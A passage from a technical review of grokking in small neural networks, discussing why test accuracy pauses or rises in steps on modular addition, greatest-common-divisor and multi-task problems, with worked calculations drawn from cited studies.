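| Logit of the right answer, 20 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Highest wrong logit | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| Margin | 1.06 | 0.07 |

In a clock network with the same frequencies, both sums would have a margin of 1.06. In the pizza network, the margin on 23 + 56 is about 14 times smaller. Suppose a memorising circuit favours the nearest rival equally strongly on both sums, and fades while the generalising circuit stays the same. After 10 + 10 comes right, the memorising circuit's strength has to halve almost four more times before 23 + 56 does. Varma proposed this kind of difference in confidence, but here it follows from the algorithm.

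The effect can be even larger in networks whose neurons square their input. For these, Pearce and colleagues derive the same formula with the first factor squared. The margin on 23 + 56 would then be about 0.02, while the margin on 10 + 10 would stay at 1.06.

Measurements on trained networks support the formula. Zhong and colleagues scored how much the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$, with 0 meaning the difference determines it completely and 1 meaning the difference has no effect. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. When they reduced the pizza network's embedding to a single circle, overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of $a-b$. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

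The network also had three extra circles that worked best on the pairs its main circles handled worst. By the end of training, these extra circles had little effect on its answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early to compensate for the weak pairs and that weight decay prunes them later. If so, the weak pairs might lag less than you would expect from the table.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the clock and the pizza as versions of one method. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that the groups have in common. Two networks can share this method and still differ in how their confidence varies with $a-b$, and the margins depend on that variation.

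The pizza factor also makes restricted accuracy harder to interpret. Restricting the logits to waves in $a+b$ removes any variation in confidence that depends on $a-b$. If a network gets its weak sums right once everything else is deleted, the deletion may have removed this variation as well as memorised answers.

### Other differences between sums, and a way to test the order

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has ordinary attention and multiplies its inputs, so it is closer to a clock. Its test sums must differ for other reasons. One is the memorising circuit, since there is no reason to expect it to favour wrong answers equally strongly on every unseen sum. Another is imperfection in the clock. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their clock network to a single circle, the right answer's logit varied with $a+b$, which the ideal formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the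 final step, which turns the angle into an answer, is slightly inaccurate. If so, sums with the same answer might come right at about the same time.

The order of the inputs matters too. If 23 + 56 is in the training set and 56 + 23 is not, a network can get the second right from the first without having learned to add. With 30% of the table in training, about 30% of the unseen sums have their mirror image in the training set. A network that simply adds the two embeddings would get all of these right as soon as it had memorised the training set, and its test accuracy would pause at about 30%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore also scored the sums without a trained mirror image separately. Modulo 61, only five of their ten transformers met the criterion for late generalisation when scored on all unseen sums, but all ten met it on the sums without a trained mirror image.

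These results don't show the order in which the network gets sums right during grokking. Zhong and colleagues measured networks that had finished training, and Nanda and colleagues' progress measures average over many sums. The claim that the network gets sums right last if they have small margins in the finished network is therefore an inference.

An experimenter could check this with little more than saved checkpoints. For a pizza network modulo 59, they could group the unseen sums by $a-b$, leave out any whose mirror image $b+a$ was in the training set, and plot test accuracy for each group. If the pizza factor sets the order, sums of equal numbers should come right early, and sums whose inputs differ by 26 or 33, like 23 + 56, should be among the last. In a clock network, the groups' curves should rise together, and grouping the sums by their answer might separate the curves better.

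## Runs that pause at intermediate accuracy

Test accuracy pauses when there is a gap in the crossing times or when the network temporarily stops improving. Varma and colleagues recorded runs in which test accuracy stayed at an intermediate level for millions of training steps. They had searched for such runs, using their theory to decide where to look.

### Training close to the critical dataset size

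In that theory, weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size. The network groks when the training set is well above this size and only memorises when it is well below.

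According to the theory, training near the critical size may settle on one circuit, which gives either ordinary grokking or no grokking. It may also settle on a mixture of circuits, so that test accuracy rises late but only part of the way, which is called semi-grokking.

In their simulation with two lookup tables, the outcome depends on $\kappa$, the number that relates a table's norm to its weight. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the final ratio of the weights is

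$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)},$$

and if $\kappa$ is 2 or more, one table takes all the weight. The exponent is 3 at the simulation's value of 1.2, but it is 18 at 1.8. Here is the effect on the five invented test examples from the extended model, whose thresholds run from 0.6 to 2.0.

| $\kappa$ | Memorising norm 5% smaller than generalising norm | Memorising norm 5% larger |
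|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Ratio 0.86, accuracy 40% | Ratio 1.16, accuracy 60% |
| 1.8 | Ratio 0.40, accuracy 0% | Ratio 2.41, accuracy 100% |

At the higher value, a network reaches intermediate accuracy only if the two circuits are almost equally efficient, so semi-grokking would be rare. Experimenters can't easily arrange this, because the efficiency of both circuits varies with the random seed. Networks trained on small datasets also take extremely long to grok.

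Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using ten seeds at each of 20 training set sizes. The sizes ranged from 1,500 to 2,050 sums, or 12% to 16% of the addition table, which is somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. They hoped that a few seeds would produce an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, making the two about equally efficient.

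At least 6 of the 200 runs ended at clearly intermediate accuracy. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels in turn, before reaching 100%. In one run with 1,532 training sums, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there until epoch 18 million and then rose to 100%. This pause would take up less than 5% of the width of a logarithmic axis from epoch 1 to epoch 32 million.

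*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports semi-grokking in networks of other sizes. Networks with a hidden size of 64, for example, generalised partially when trained on between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and almost perfectly at 3,000. However, these results are averages over 11 seeds. If six networks reached 100% and five stayed near zero, the average would be about 55% even though no network had stopped halfway.

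### What a plotting bug does and doesn't affect

Varma and colleagues' paper illustrates semi-grokking with a run that ended at 83% test accuracy. The run's test accuracy curve has several sudden spikes before it settles, and its training loss keeps fluctuating within a fixed range. Rohin Shah, who led the work with Varma, later told the company Arize AI in written answers that the spikes were probably not real, because the team had recently found a bug in its graphing code.

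This remark is a reason to disregard the spikes. Shah discussed the fluctuating training loss separately. He had no specific explanation for it, but suggested that noise might make training switch back and forth between two similarly efficient circuits. He didn't mention the plateaus or the final accuracies. A bug that adds brief spikes is unlikely to produce a plateau lasting 10 million epochs, but replotting the saved measurements would be a simple way to check.

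### Does one generalising circuit replace another?

A balance between two fixed circuits explains why accuracy might settle at 55%, but not why it would rise again 10 million epochs later. Varma and colleagues conjecture that a network can learn several generalising circuits, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. Each rise would then occur when training strengthens a circuit more efficient than any before it. They guess that with more training, many runs that ended at middling accuracy would have reached 100%, and many that never generalised would have done so at least partially.

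There is some evidence that generalising circuits differ in efficiency. Generalising networks trained from different seeds need considerably different parameter norms to produce the same logit, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the choice of frequencies may be one reason. Four waves of height 1 give the right answer a lead of 1.33 when they use the frequencies from 575-lab's modulo 113 run, but only 1.10 when they use 14, 35, 41 and 52, four of the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network. If waves of equal height need equal norms, the first set is more efficient.

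The ungrokking experiments support the same conclusion. Networks that had first learned the whole table fell to about 70% accuracy when they continued training on 800 to 1,000 sums. A network that started from scratch ended at about 70% with roughly 2,000 sums. The networks trained on the whole table may have started with a more efficient generalising circuit that could persist on less data. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because it depends on which circuits happen to form during training. Shah estimated the typical value at 500 to 1,000 sums, well below the sizes at which the group saw semi-grokking.

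But none of this shows one circuit replacing another during a run. The closest evidence comes from the run with 1,532 sums, in which the parameter norm dropped suddenly as accuracy rose from 55% to 100%. A more efficient circuit would lower the norm, but so would any shift of weight from memorising to generalising. This is also only one run, which Varma and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, and its test loss later rose for reasons they can't explain.

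There are no measurements of which frequencies the network uses before, during and after the pause, though saved checkpoints would be enough to make them. If a new circuit replaces the old one, the early frequencies should fade as others grow. If the early frequencies remain and the network adds another, it has improved its existing circuit, much as 575-lab's network did when it added frequencies one after another.

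### Test answers that the training split leaves open

Some runs stop below 100% because the training examples don't contain enough information to answer every test question. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) calculates this limit exactly for 100-cell modular addition tables with up to three whole rows held out. A row contains all the sums with the same first number. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so if a number never appears in the first position during training, the examples don't show how it behaves there.

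The test set always had 30 cells. If the rule could be any in a stated class, holding out a row makes ten of those cells impossible to work out. The ceiling is the expected accuracy of the best possible predictor.

| Rows held out | Cells it can work out | Cells it must guess | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 71% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 43% |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 14% |

These ceilings include a one-in-seven chance of guessing each undetermined cell correctly. With one row held out, for instance, the expected score is $(20 + 10/7)/30$, or 71%.

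Ootani then trained 12 transformers for each row of the table at each of three sizes, from 12,000 to 50 million parameters. None of the 144 runs ended significantly above its ceiling, so using a larger network didn't make up for the missing information.

The test can only detect large violations of the ceiling, because each test set is small and the analysis corrects for 144 comparisons. With two rows held out, the ceiling corresponds to 13 of the 30 cells, but a network would have had to answer about 23 correctly for the test to detect a violation. One of the smallest networks reached 70%, or 21 cells, on two successive checks with two rows held out. Ootani also warns against using a run's best accuracy instead of its final accuracy, because with about 150 checks per run, lucky guesses produced four false violations.

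This kind of ceiling can't explain the pause in the run with 1,532 sums, because that run later reached 100% accuracy on the same split. It also probably doesn't explain the runs that Varma and colleagues saw end at middling accuracy. With 1,500 random sums modulo 113, each number appears in each position about 13 times on average, and the chance that any number is missing from either position is less than one in a thousand.

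Training data can also be sufficient in principle but too scarce for a particular training procedure. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The model grokked when trained on 45% of the addition table, but with 40% its test accuracy stayed below 100%.

They argue that the number of training sums matters less than the number of sums the network could answer if it knew that order is irrelevant. They measure this as the share of pairs that appear in training in at least one order, such as 23 + 56 or 56 + 23. This coverage is 64% when they train on a random 40% of the table and 70% when they train on 45%. When they trained on half the table but kept both orders of each sum on the same side of the split, coverage dropped to 50% and test accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. When they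 relaxed this rule, grokking returned between 65% and 68% coverage, close to the range for random splits.

This threshold is an empirical result, not a limit on what the data allow. Varma and colleagues' transformers reached 100% test accuracy when trained on about 12% of a larger table, using weight decay and millions of epochs. Tian and colleagues used no weight decay, gradually lowered the learning rate and stopped after 150,000 epochs. Their network might have needed longer training or a different procedure rather than more data.

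### Bursts from an unstable optimiser

Accuracy might also change in bursts because training is unstable. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) studied adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Late in training with these optimisers, stable and unstable periods can alternate. The norm of the last layer's weights follows the same cycle, called a slingshot, growing and then levelling off each time.

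Without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot. Thilak's later journal version, *The Slingshot Effect*, softens this to "predominantly". If each slingshot corrected the model's answers on a group of test examples and little changed in between, test accuracy would rise in steps.

Notsawo and colleagues describe related disturbances in training logs, where the loss jumps and falls back, accuracy drops and recovers, and the weights suddenly change direction. They also measured oscillations in training loss over the first 400 steps for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The resulting map resembled a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. Early oscillations may therefore help predict whether a run will generalise, but this comparison doesn't show that a later oscillation makes accuracy rise.

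*The slingshot helps with learning* found that slingshots tended to lower test loss in experiments on parity with one-hidden-layer networks. But they aren't enough to produce generalisation. Tian and colleagues saw similar spikes in the runs whose test accuracy stayed low because both orders of each sum were on the same side of the split. Those runs used the same model, optimiser and number of training examples as the runs that grokked.

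Slingshots also probably don't explain semi-grokking in general, since Varma and colleagues report that most of their experiments had no slingshots or oscillations. The run that ended at 83% is harder to judge because its training loss fluctuated.

### Solutions that work for only some questions

A network may also pause because it has found a method that works on only part of the test set. In the conjecture of Varma and colleagues, by contrast, even an early generalising circuit may support the right answer to every question but be outweighed by the memorising circuit on some.

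One partial method is to memorise sums without regard to order, which works only for test sums that appear in the training set with their two numbers swapped. In the semi-grokking experiment, these make up 12% to 16% of the test sums, too few to explain a plateau at 55%.

An incomplete version of the pizza algorithm could produce a higher plateau. Zhong and colleagues removed circles from a trained pizza network, which still answered about a third of the sums correctly with one circle and over 90% with three. A network that acquired its circles one at a time might pause near these values, but the experiment doesn't show that training passes through these stages. Plateaus are easier to predict when a task consists of separate skills, such as recognising divisibility by different numbers.

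### Telling the causes apart in a training log

Training logs usually contain only total accuracy and loss, which are rarely enough to identify why a run paused. Also recording the parameter norm and which test examples the model gets right at each evaluation would help a great deal.

| Cause | Sign during the pause | Sign when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched circuits, then a more efficient one | The generalising circuit's logits alone answer almost every test question | Parameter norm drops and the main frequencies change |
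| Missing information in the training split | Errors fall on the undetermined questions, whatever the seed or network size | It ends only if the experimenter adds informative examples |
| Optimiser instability | The loss and the last layer's norm show repeated cycles | Accuracy rises just after a jump in loss and a sudden change in the weights |
| Partial solution | Correct examples share a property, such as having a mirror image in training | A new group of examples becomes correct, often in several runs at the same accuracy level |

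To test whether the rise in accuracy depends on instability, the experimenter could resume training from a checkpoint just before the rise, with a lower learning rate. If accuracy still rises but the loss no longer jumps, the instability wasn't necessary. The rise may come later even if instability plays no part, because a lower learning rate slows all learning.

Changing the strength of weight decay would help test whether a pause comes from evenly matched circuits. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, this strength affects how fast weight moves between the circuits but not which one is more efficient. Their ungrokking experiments supported this, since final accuracy hardly depended on it. Stronger weight decay should therefore change the length of a pause more than the accuracy at which it occurs.

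The published measurements for the run with 1,532 sums rule out a ceiling and are consistent with a change to a more efficient circuit. A partial solution also remains possible, because total accuracy doesn't show which 55% of the test sums the network got right.

### Studies that leave paused runs out

Some experiments need a single time at which a run generalises, which is hard to define when accuracy pauses. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs while test accuracy was still at chance, then restored it and measured how much earlier or later accuracy passed a threshold. When they did this early in the flat stretch, the shifts followed no consistent order. When they did it later, but still before test accuracy rose, stronger weight decay led to earlier generalisation and weaker weight decay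 delayed it.

Their main task was to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even, or one of each. They trained 1,000 networks and kept only runs that met three conditions:

- Test accuracy reached 60% at least 5,000 epochs after training accuracy reached 99%.
- Test accuracy went from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs.
- Final test accuracy was at least 95%.

Of the 1,000 networks, 177 met the final-accuracy condition and 105 met all three, so the other two conditions excluded 72 of the 177 successful runs, or 41%. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of the 105. Some of the 72 may have been excluded only because they generalised too soon. A run that paused at 85% could also still qualify, since the second condition covers only the range from 55% to 75%, so the 41% is not the share of runs that paused.

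For a second task, parity with three relevant bits among 50, Lin and Wang added a stricter condition: test accuracy could not fall from one check to the next between first reaching 60% and reaching 99%. They say they meant to exclude reversals and fluctuations in several stages. Only 24 of 508 runs passed. A perfectly flat plateau would meet the condition, but on a test set of 1,000 examples checked every epoch, a long plateau would almost certainly include a small dip.

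The selection suits their purpose, but it means the effect of weight decay on timing was shown only for runs with one concentrated rise. In a run with two rises, the same change in weight decay might make the first happen earlier and the second later, and measuring with a single threshold would detect only one of these effects. The sharp curves in the selected runs also aren't evidence that grokking is usually sharp on those tasks.

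Lin and Wang's third task avoids this problem because they analysed all 16 networks they trained. The networks learned addition modulo 67 from 25% of the possible pairs. All 16 grokked, and Lin and Wang describe the rise as single and relatively sharp. Varma and colleagues found long plateaus on the same kind of task when they trained on only 12% to 16% of the pairs. This fits the idea that pauses become common when training data are barely sufficient, although the two experiments also used different networks and moduli. Gradually reducing the training share and analysing every run would show where the plateaus begin.

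## Tasks learned part by part: small sums and greatest common divisors

Plateaus are easier to explain when a task divides into parts we can name in advance. In a small addition table, the parts are groups of numbers that the network has to place correctly relative to one another. For greatest common divisors, they are prime factors. In both cases we can work out which test examples should be correct at each stage and compare these predictions with trained networks.

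### When two sums look the same to the decoder

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) mostly studies ordinary rather than modular addition. With the numbers 0 to 9, there are 55 addition problems if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as one. The model gives each number $i$ a trainable embedding $E_i$. To answer $i + j$, it adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer.

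The decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so it must give the same answer for any two pairs of numbers whose embeddings have the same sum. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, a network that has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8 will also answer 14 for 5 + 9. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, with 5 and 9 at opposite corners.

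Trained embeddings never match exactly, so Liu and colleagues count a parallelogram as closed when

$$\bigl|(E_i + E_j) - (E_m + E_n)\bigr| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Their predicted accuracy is the share of the whole table that consists of training sums and of unseen sums that form a closed parallelogram with a training sum of the same value.

Unlike the tolerance in linear regression, $\delta$ affects only the predicted accuracy, not the measured one. In the real network, the decoder determines how close two totals have to be, and $\delta$ stands in for that distance.

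### Two unseen sums that come right at different times

Training can directly close only the parallelograms between two training sums with the same answer. Closing these may then force others to close, including some that contain an unseen sum. A table small enough to solve by hand shows how this works.

Take the 15 sums of two different numbers from 0 to 5. Hold out 0 + 5 and 1 + 4, and train on the other 13, which include 2 + 3. The answers 3, 4, 6 and 7 each have two training sums, so training pushes the embeddings towards four equations:

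$$\begin{aligned} E_0 + E_3 &= E_1 + E_2, & E_0 + E_4 &= E_1 + E_3,\\ E_1 + E_5 &= E_2 + E_4, & E_2 + E_5 &= E_3 + E_4. \end{aligned}$$

Adding the second and third gives $E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3$, so the network can answer 0 + 5 from 2 + 3. Adding the first and fourth gives $E_0 + E_5 = E_1 + E_4$. The sum 1 + 4 is therefore linked to 2 + 3 only through 0 + 5.

For the timing, Liu and colleagues use a simplified theory that leaves out the decoder. It replaces the training loss with the average squared gap in the training parallelograms, relative to the overall size of the embeddings, and lets the embeddings move downhill on it. The gaps then shrink as sums of exponentials. Let $x$ be the gap between 0 + 5 and 2 + 3, and $y$ the gap between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. For this table, the equations give

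$$y(t) = y_0\,e^{-kt}, \qquad x(t) = \tfrac12 y_0\,e^{-kt} + \bigl(x_0 - \tfrac12 y_0\bigr)e^{-3kt}.$$

Here are the two gaps for $k = 0.001$ per step, a tolerance of 0.01 and invented starting gaps of 4 and 2.

| Step | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for 0 + 5 | 4.00 | 0.143 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Gap for 1 + 4 | 2.00 | 0.271 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
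| Accuracy on all 15 sums | 87% | 87% | 87% | 93% | 100% |

The network gets 0 + 5 right at about step 4,605 and 1 + 4 at about step 5,298, although the gap for 0 + 5 was twice as large at the start. The second exponential soon decays to nearly zero, after which the gap for 0 + 5 is half the gap for 1 + 4. The plateau between them therefore lasts $\ln 2/k$, or 693 steps, for almost any starting positions. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 delays both sums by 2,303 steps but doesn't change the length of the plateau.

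Larger tables have more gaps and more rates. Liu and colleagues call the slowest nonzero rate the grokking rate, because it determines how long the whole structure takes to form. If the training sums leave some embedding free to move, the corresponding rate is zero and the gaps that depend on it never close. With the numbers 0 to 9, the training set must usually include about 40% of the table, or 22 sums, to fix the whole arrangement.

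### How far the parallelogram theory has been tested

Liu and colleagues trained many networks with one-dimensional embeddings on this table, varying the size of the training set. The predicted accuracy closely matched the measured accuracy. But part of this match is automatic, because both accuracies are calculated over the whole table, including the training examples. A network that has fitted 80% of the table scores at least 80% on both.

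The comparison also uses finished networks, so it doesn't show that networks learn unseen sums one by one as the matching parallelograms close. The evidence on timing is about the embeddings, whose positions in one example followed paths similar to those in the simplified theory and settled after a similar number of training steps.

The test is harder to apply to larger networks. If the embeddings have many dimensions, the decoder can learn to ignore most of them. Two totals may then be far apart in the ignored dimensions and still produce the same answer, so the test would miss parallelograms that the network uses.

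Varma and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain semi-grokking. They say it covers one non-modular task and an inexpressive architecture, in which generalisation is perfect once the data determine the right structure.

The theory allows for some partial accuracy. A training set may force only some of the parallelograms to close, and Liu and colleagues found that trained networks usually form fewer of them than the data would allow. But a shortage of data can't explain the long pause at about 55% in the run with 1,532 training sums, because the pause ended without any new data. To explain it, the theory would need two large groups of sums whose gaps close millions of epochs apart. Nothing in the theory suggests that modular addition has such groups, so the objection seems right for that run.

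### Greatest common divisors and the list of learned divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to calculate it for random pairs of numbers up to a million. The transformers read each number as a string of digits in some base and write the answer in the same base.

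The network's answers follow a simple rule, even when they are wrong. In effect, it has learned a list of divisors, and it answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, each divisor on the list is one of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 multiplied by one of 1, 5 and 25. For 30 and 45, whose greatest common divisor is 15, the network answers 5. If the correct answer is 7, it answers 1. Charton found that for 99.9% of pairs, the answer depended only on the greatest common divisor of the inputs.

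Networks learn the divisors of the base first because the last digits are enough to test for them. In base 10, for example, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, but its last digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3. The choice of base therefore matters far more than the size of the network. Accuracy reached 94.7% with base 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, but stayed at about 61% with base 31, which is prime, in networks from 300,000 to several hundred million parameters.

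The network learns new divisors in batches, because when it learns a prime power, it also learns the products of that power with divisors it has already learned. In one run with base 30, the network could soon recognise 17 of the first 100 possible answers. It learned 25 at around epoch 50, along with 50, 75 and 100. At around epoch 220 it learned 8, 24, 40 and 72, and at epoch 660 it learned 27 and 54.

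The rule also gives every test pair a crossing time. If $T(q)$ is the epoch at which the network learns the prime power $q$, a pair with greatest common divisor $k$ becomes correct at

$$\tau(k) = \max_q T(q),$$

where $q$ runs over the prime powers that multiply to $k$. A pair whose greatest common divisor is 12, for example, comes right once the network has learned both 3 and 4.

With large bases, the network sometimes also learns small primes that don't divide the base. In a run with base 1000, it had learned the products of powers of 2 and 5 by epoch 84, and the training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193.

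### How high each step should be

We can calculate the height of the steps from number theory alone. Two large random numbers have greatest common divisor $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. A network that always answers 1 is right 60.8% of the time, which is why accuracy in base 31 is high even though the network has learned so little. The accuracy of a network that follows the rule perfectly is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers on the list. Learning a prime $p$ and all of its powers multiplies that accuracy by $p^2/(p^2-1)$.

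The calculation is idealised because a real network learns only a few powers of each prime. The last column gives the best accuracy Charton measured in six runs for one base with exactly those prime factors.

| Primes fully learned | Calculated accuracy | Base | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 84.4% | 10 | 84.7% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 95.0% | 30 | 94.7% |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 97.0% | 420 | 96.8% |

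A network that has learned the primes 2 and 5 should thus gain 10.6 percentage points of accuracy when it learns 3, but only 2.0 more when it then learns 7. Charton's appendix gives a theoretical accuracy of 88.6% for base 10, but its formula for bases with several prime factors is wrong. Computing the sum directly gives 84.4%, which is much closer to the measured accuracy.

The measurements in the table come from separate networks, so base 2023 is a better test for steps within a single run. Because 2023 is 7 × 17², the network starts with almost none of the common divisors. Charton reports when the network learned each new divisor, counting it as learned when the network is right on 90% of the pairs that have it as their greatest common divisor. The accuracies below are again calculated, this time using only the powers that the network learned.

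| Stage | Epoch | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 7 and 17 | Before 101 | 62.2% |
| Learns 3 | 101 | 69.2% |
| Learns 2 | 205 | 86.5% |
| Learns 4 | 599 | 90.8% |

Measured accuracy rose from 63% to 91%, close to the values in the first and last rows. If the rule held throughout, the curve should have plateaued at about 86.5% for almost 400 epochs. The list of learned divisors is the only adjustable input to this calculation, so it is a much stricter test than choosing thresholds to fit an accuracy curve.

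A step in learning can barely change the network's accuracy. For the base 30 run, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 93.2% at the start, then 93.4%, 94.5% and 94.6% after the three steps. Over the same period, the number of divisors the network could identify correctly rose from 17 to 27. This count gives each possible divisor equal weight, whereas accuracy depends mostly on the small ones.

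Accuracy can also swing when the network has learned nothing new. Charton trained some networks on data in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often. These networks still sorted pairs into the same groups, but no answer within a group was more common than the others, and the answer the network gave for a group changed from epoch to epoch. In one run with base 10, ordinary test accuracy was 81% at epoch 266 and 6% at epoch 267, yet the network gave the right answer for 14 of the 100 divisors at both epochs. For pairs with no common factor above 1, which make up 61% of the test set, it answered 1 at epoch 266 and 11 or 19 at epoch 267.

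### Why the later divisors take so long

Large greatest common divisors are rare in random pairs. Only about 250 of the 300,000 training pairs in an epoch have a greatest common divisor of 27. Charton replaced 5% of the training data with pairs in which all greatest common divisors up to 100 were equally common. With base 30, the network then predicted 25 divisors correctly after 30 epochs instead of 250, and 27 divisors after 175 epochs instead of 660.

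Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. To reach 25 correct answers, the network had to learn 8, but the new mixture makes pairs whose greatest common divisor is a multiple of 8 only about a third more common. The change also didn't help with large bases. With base 1000, the network learned 15 divisors instead of 22.

The sharpness of the steps also depends on the training data. When Charton included many more small numbers among the inputs, the networks learned more divisors but took several epochs to learn each one. During those epochs, they sometimes gave the old value and sometimes the new one, for example 7 or 49. The accuracy curve still had steps, but each rise was more gradual.

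Researchers use "grokking" more loosely for these tasks than for modular addition. Charton continually generated new training pairs from about a trillion possibilities, so the network never had a small training set to memorise. He says that overfitting cannot happen, and that the resemblance to grokking is the sudden change after a long flat stretch in the training loss. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite his work when they note that an effect is usually considered more typical of grokking if training accuracy is nearly perfect, rather than merely stuck at some level. These experiments are good evidence about steps in test accuracy, but they involve no gap between training and test accuracy.

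### Networks that learn one feature at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a general explanation for why the loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. They study two-layer networks whose weights start very close to zero. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each one slowly turns towards a direction that would reduce the remaining error, and grows as it turns. When the first neuron grows large enough to affect the output, the loss drops and the error changes, so the neurons that are still dormant start turning towards a different direction.

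In the modular addition networks, a dormant neuron of size $r$ grows at a rate proportional to $r^2$ once its direction has settled. Its growth speeds up as it gets larger, so the wait before the loss drops is long and the drop itself is short. If the neuron starts at 0.01 and becomes active at 1, growing from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about half of the wait, while the last doubling, from 0.5 to 1, takes about 1%.

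The theory also predicts which feature comes first. In these experiments, each number is represented by a list of $p$ values, and adding 1 shifts the list by one place. Any list is a combination of waves, and Kunin and colleagues show that the network learns the strongest wave first. In one example with $p = 20$, the list contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero as the network learns each wave in turn. For neurons of the same size, halving a wave's strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

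Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend this in *Sequential Group Composition* to longer sequences and to operations in which order matters, such as successive shuffles. The network has to combine all the elements of a sequence into one. They prove that two-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn this task one irreducible representation at a time. Irreducible representations are the basic components of such an operation, like the separate frequencies in modular addition. The order in which the network learns them again depends on how the inputs are encoded.

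Neither result directly explains a staircase in test accuracy during grokking. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues trained on every possible pair, so they had no unseen sums, and the steps they found are in the loss. The rule for the order also can't predict which frequency forms first in most grokking experiments, because they encode each number as an arbitrary symbol, which makes all the frequencies equally strong. Something else, such as the random starting weights, must determine the order. A new frequency in modular addition can also strengthen the right answer on every sum at once, whereas learning the divisor 3 helps only with pairs in which both numbers are divisible by 3.

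The flat stretches in Charton's runs might have the same explanation, with a detector for divisibility by 3 growing unnoticed until it affects the output. This is only a conjecture, because his transformers are deeper and don't start from vanishingly small weights. One could test it by measuring how well a simple readout of the hidden layers detects divisibility by 3 before epoch 188.

### Several operations in one network

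When a network has to learn several operations at once, it memorises its training data as in ordinary grokking, but the experimenter knows the parts of the task. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible pairs of numbers modulo 97. For each pair, the network had to give the product, the sum of the squares and the ordinary sum. The three operations shared all of the network except the final layer. The table gives the step at which test accuracy first reached 90% on each operation, in the three runs with the strongest weight decay.

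| Run | Product | Sum of squares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 2 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

If accuracy on each operation rose quickly, the average test accuracy over all three would rise in clear stages in the first run. It would stay near one third for most of the 6,900 training steps after the network learned products, then near two thirds until it learned sums. In the third run, the whole sequence takes only 1,600 steps, so the average might look like a single rise on a logarithmic axis.

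The order is much less consistent with weaker weight decay, although Xu describes it as consistent. Xu reports 15 successful runs with three operations, at five strengths of weight decay. The network learned products first or tied for first in 14 of them, but only six followed the full order of products, squares and then sums. The gaps between operations are also short compared with the time taken to learn the first one. In the slowest run, the network took about 225,000 steps to learn products and learned the last operation about 7,000 steps later.

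The results for two operations are weaker still. At the four higher strengths of weight decay, products led sums by 67 to 200 steps on average, but Xu saved checkpoints only every 100 or 200 steps. At the lowest strength, Xu mentions a single exception in the text, in which sums led by 100 steps. In the averages for the same three runs, sums led by 866 steps, so one of these figures must be wrong.

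It isn't clear why products come first. Xu suggests that the sum of squares follows products because both involve multiplication, but this doesn't explain why products come before sums. For a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 has the same structure as adding modulo 96, so neither operation is obviously simpler. Training the same network on each operation separately, with the same random seeds, would show whether it learns products faster even then, or only when the operations share most of its weights.

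## Language-model pretraining, where different data are learned at different times

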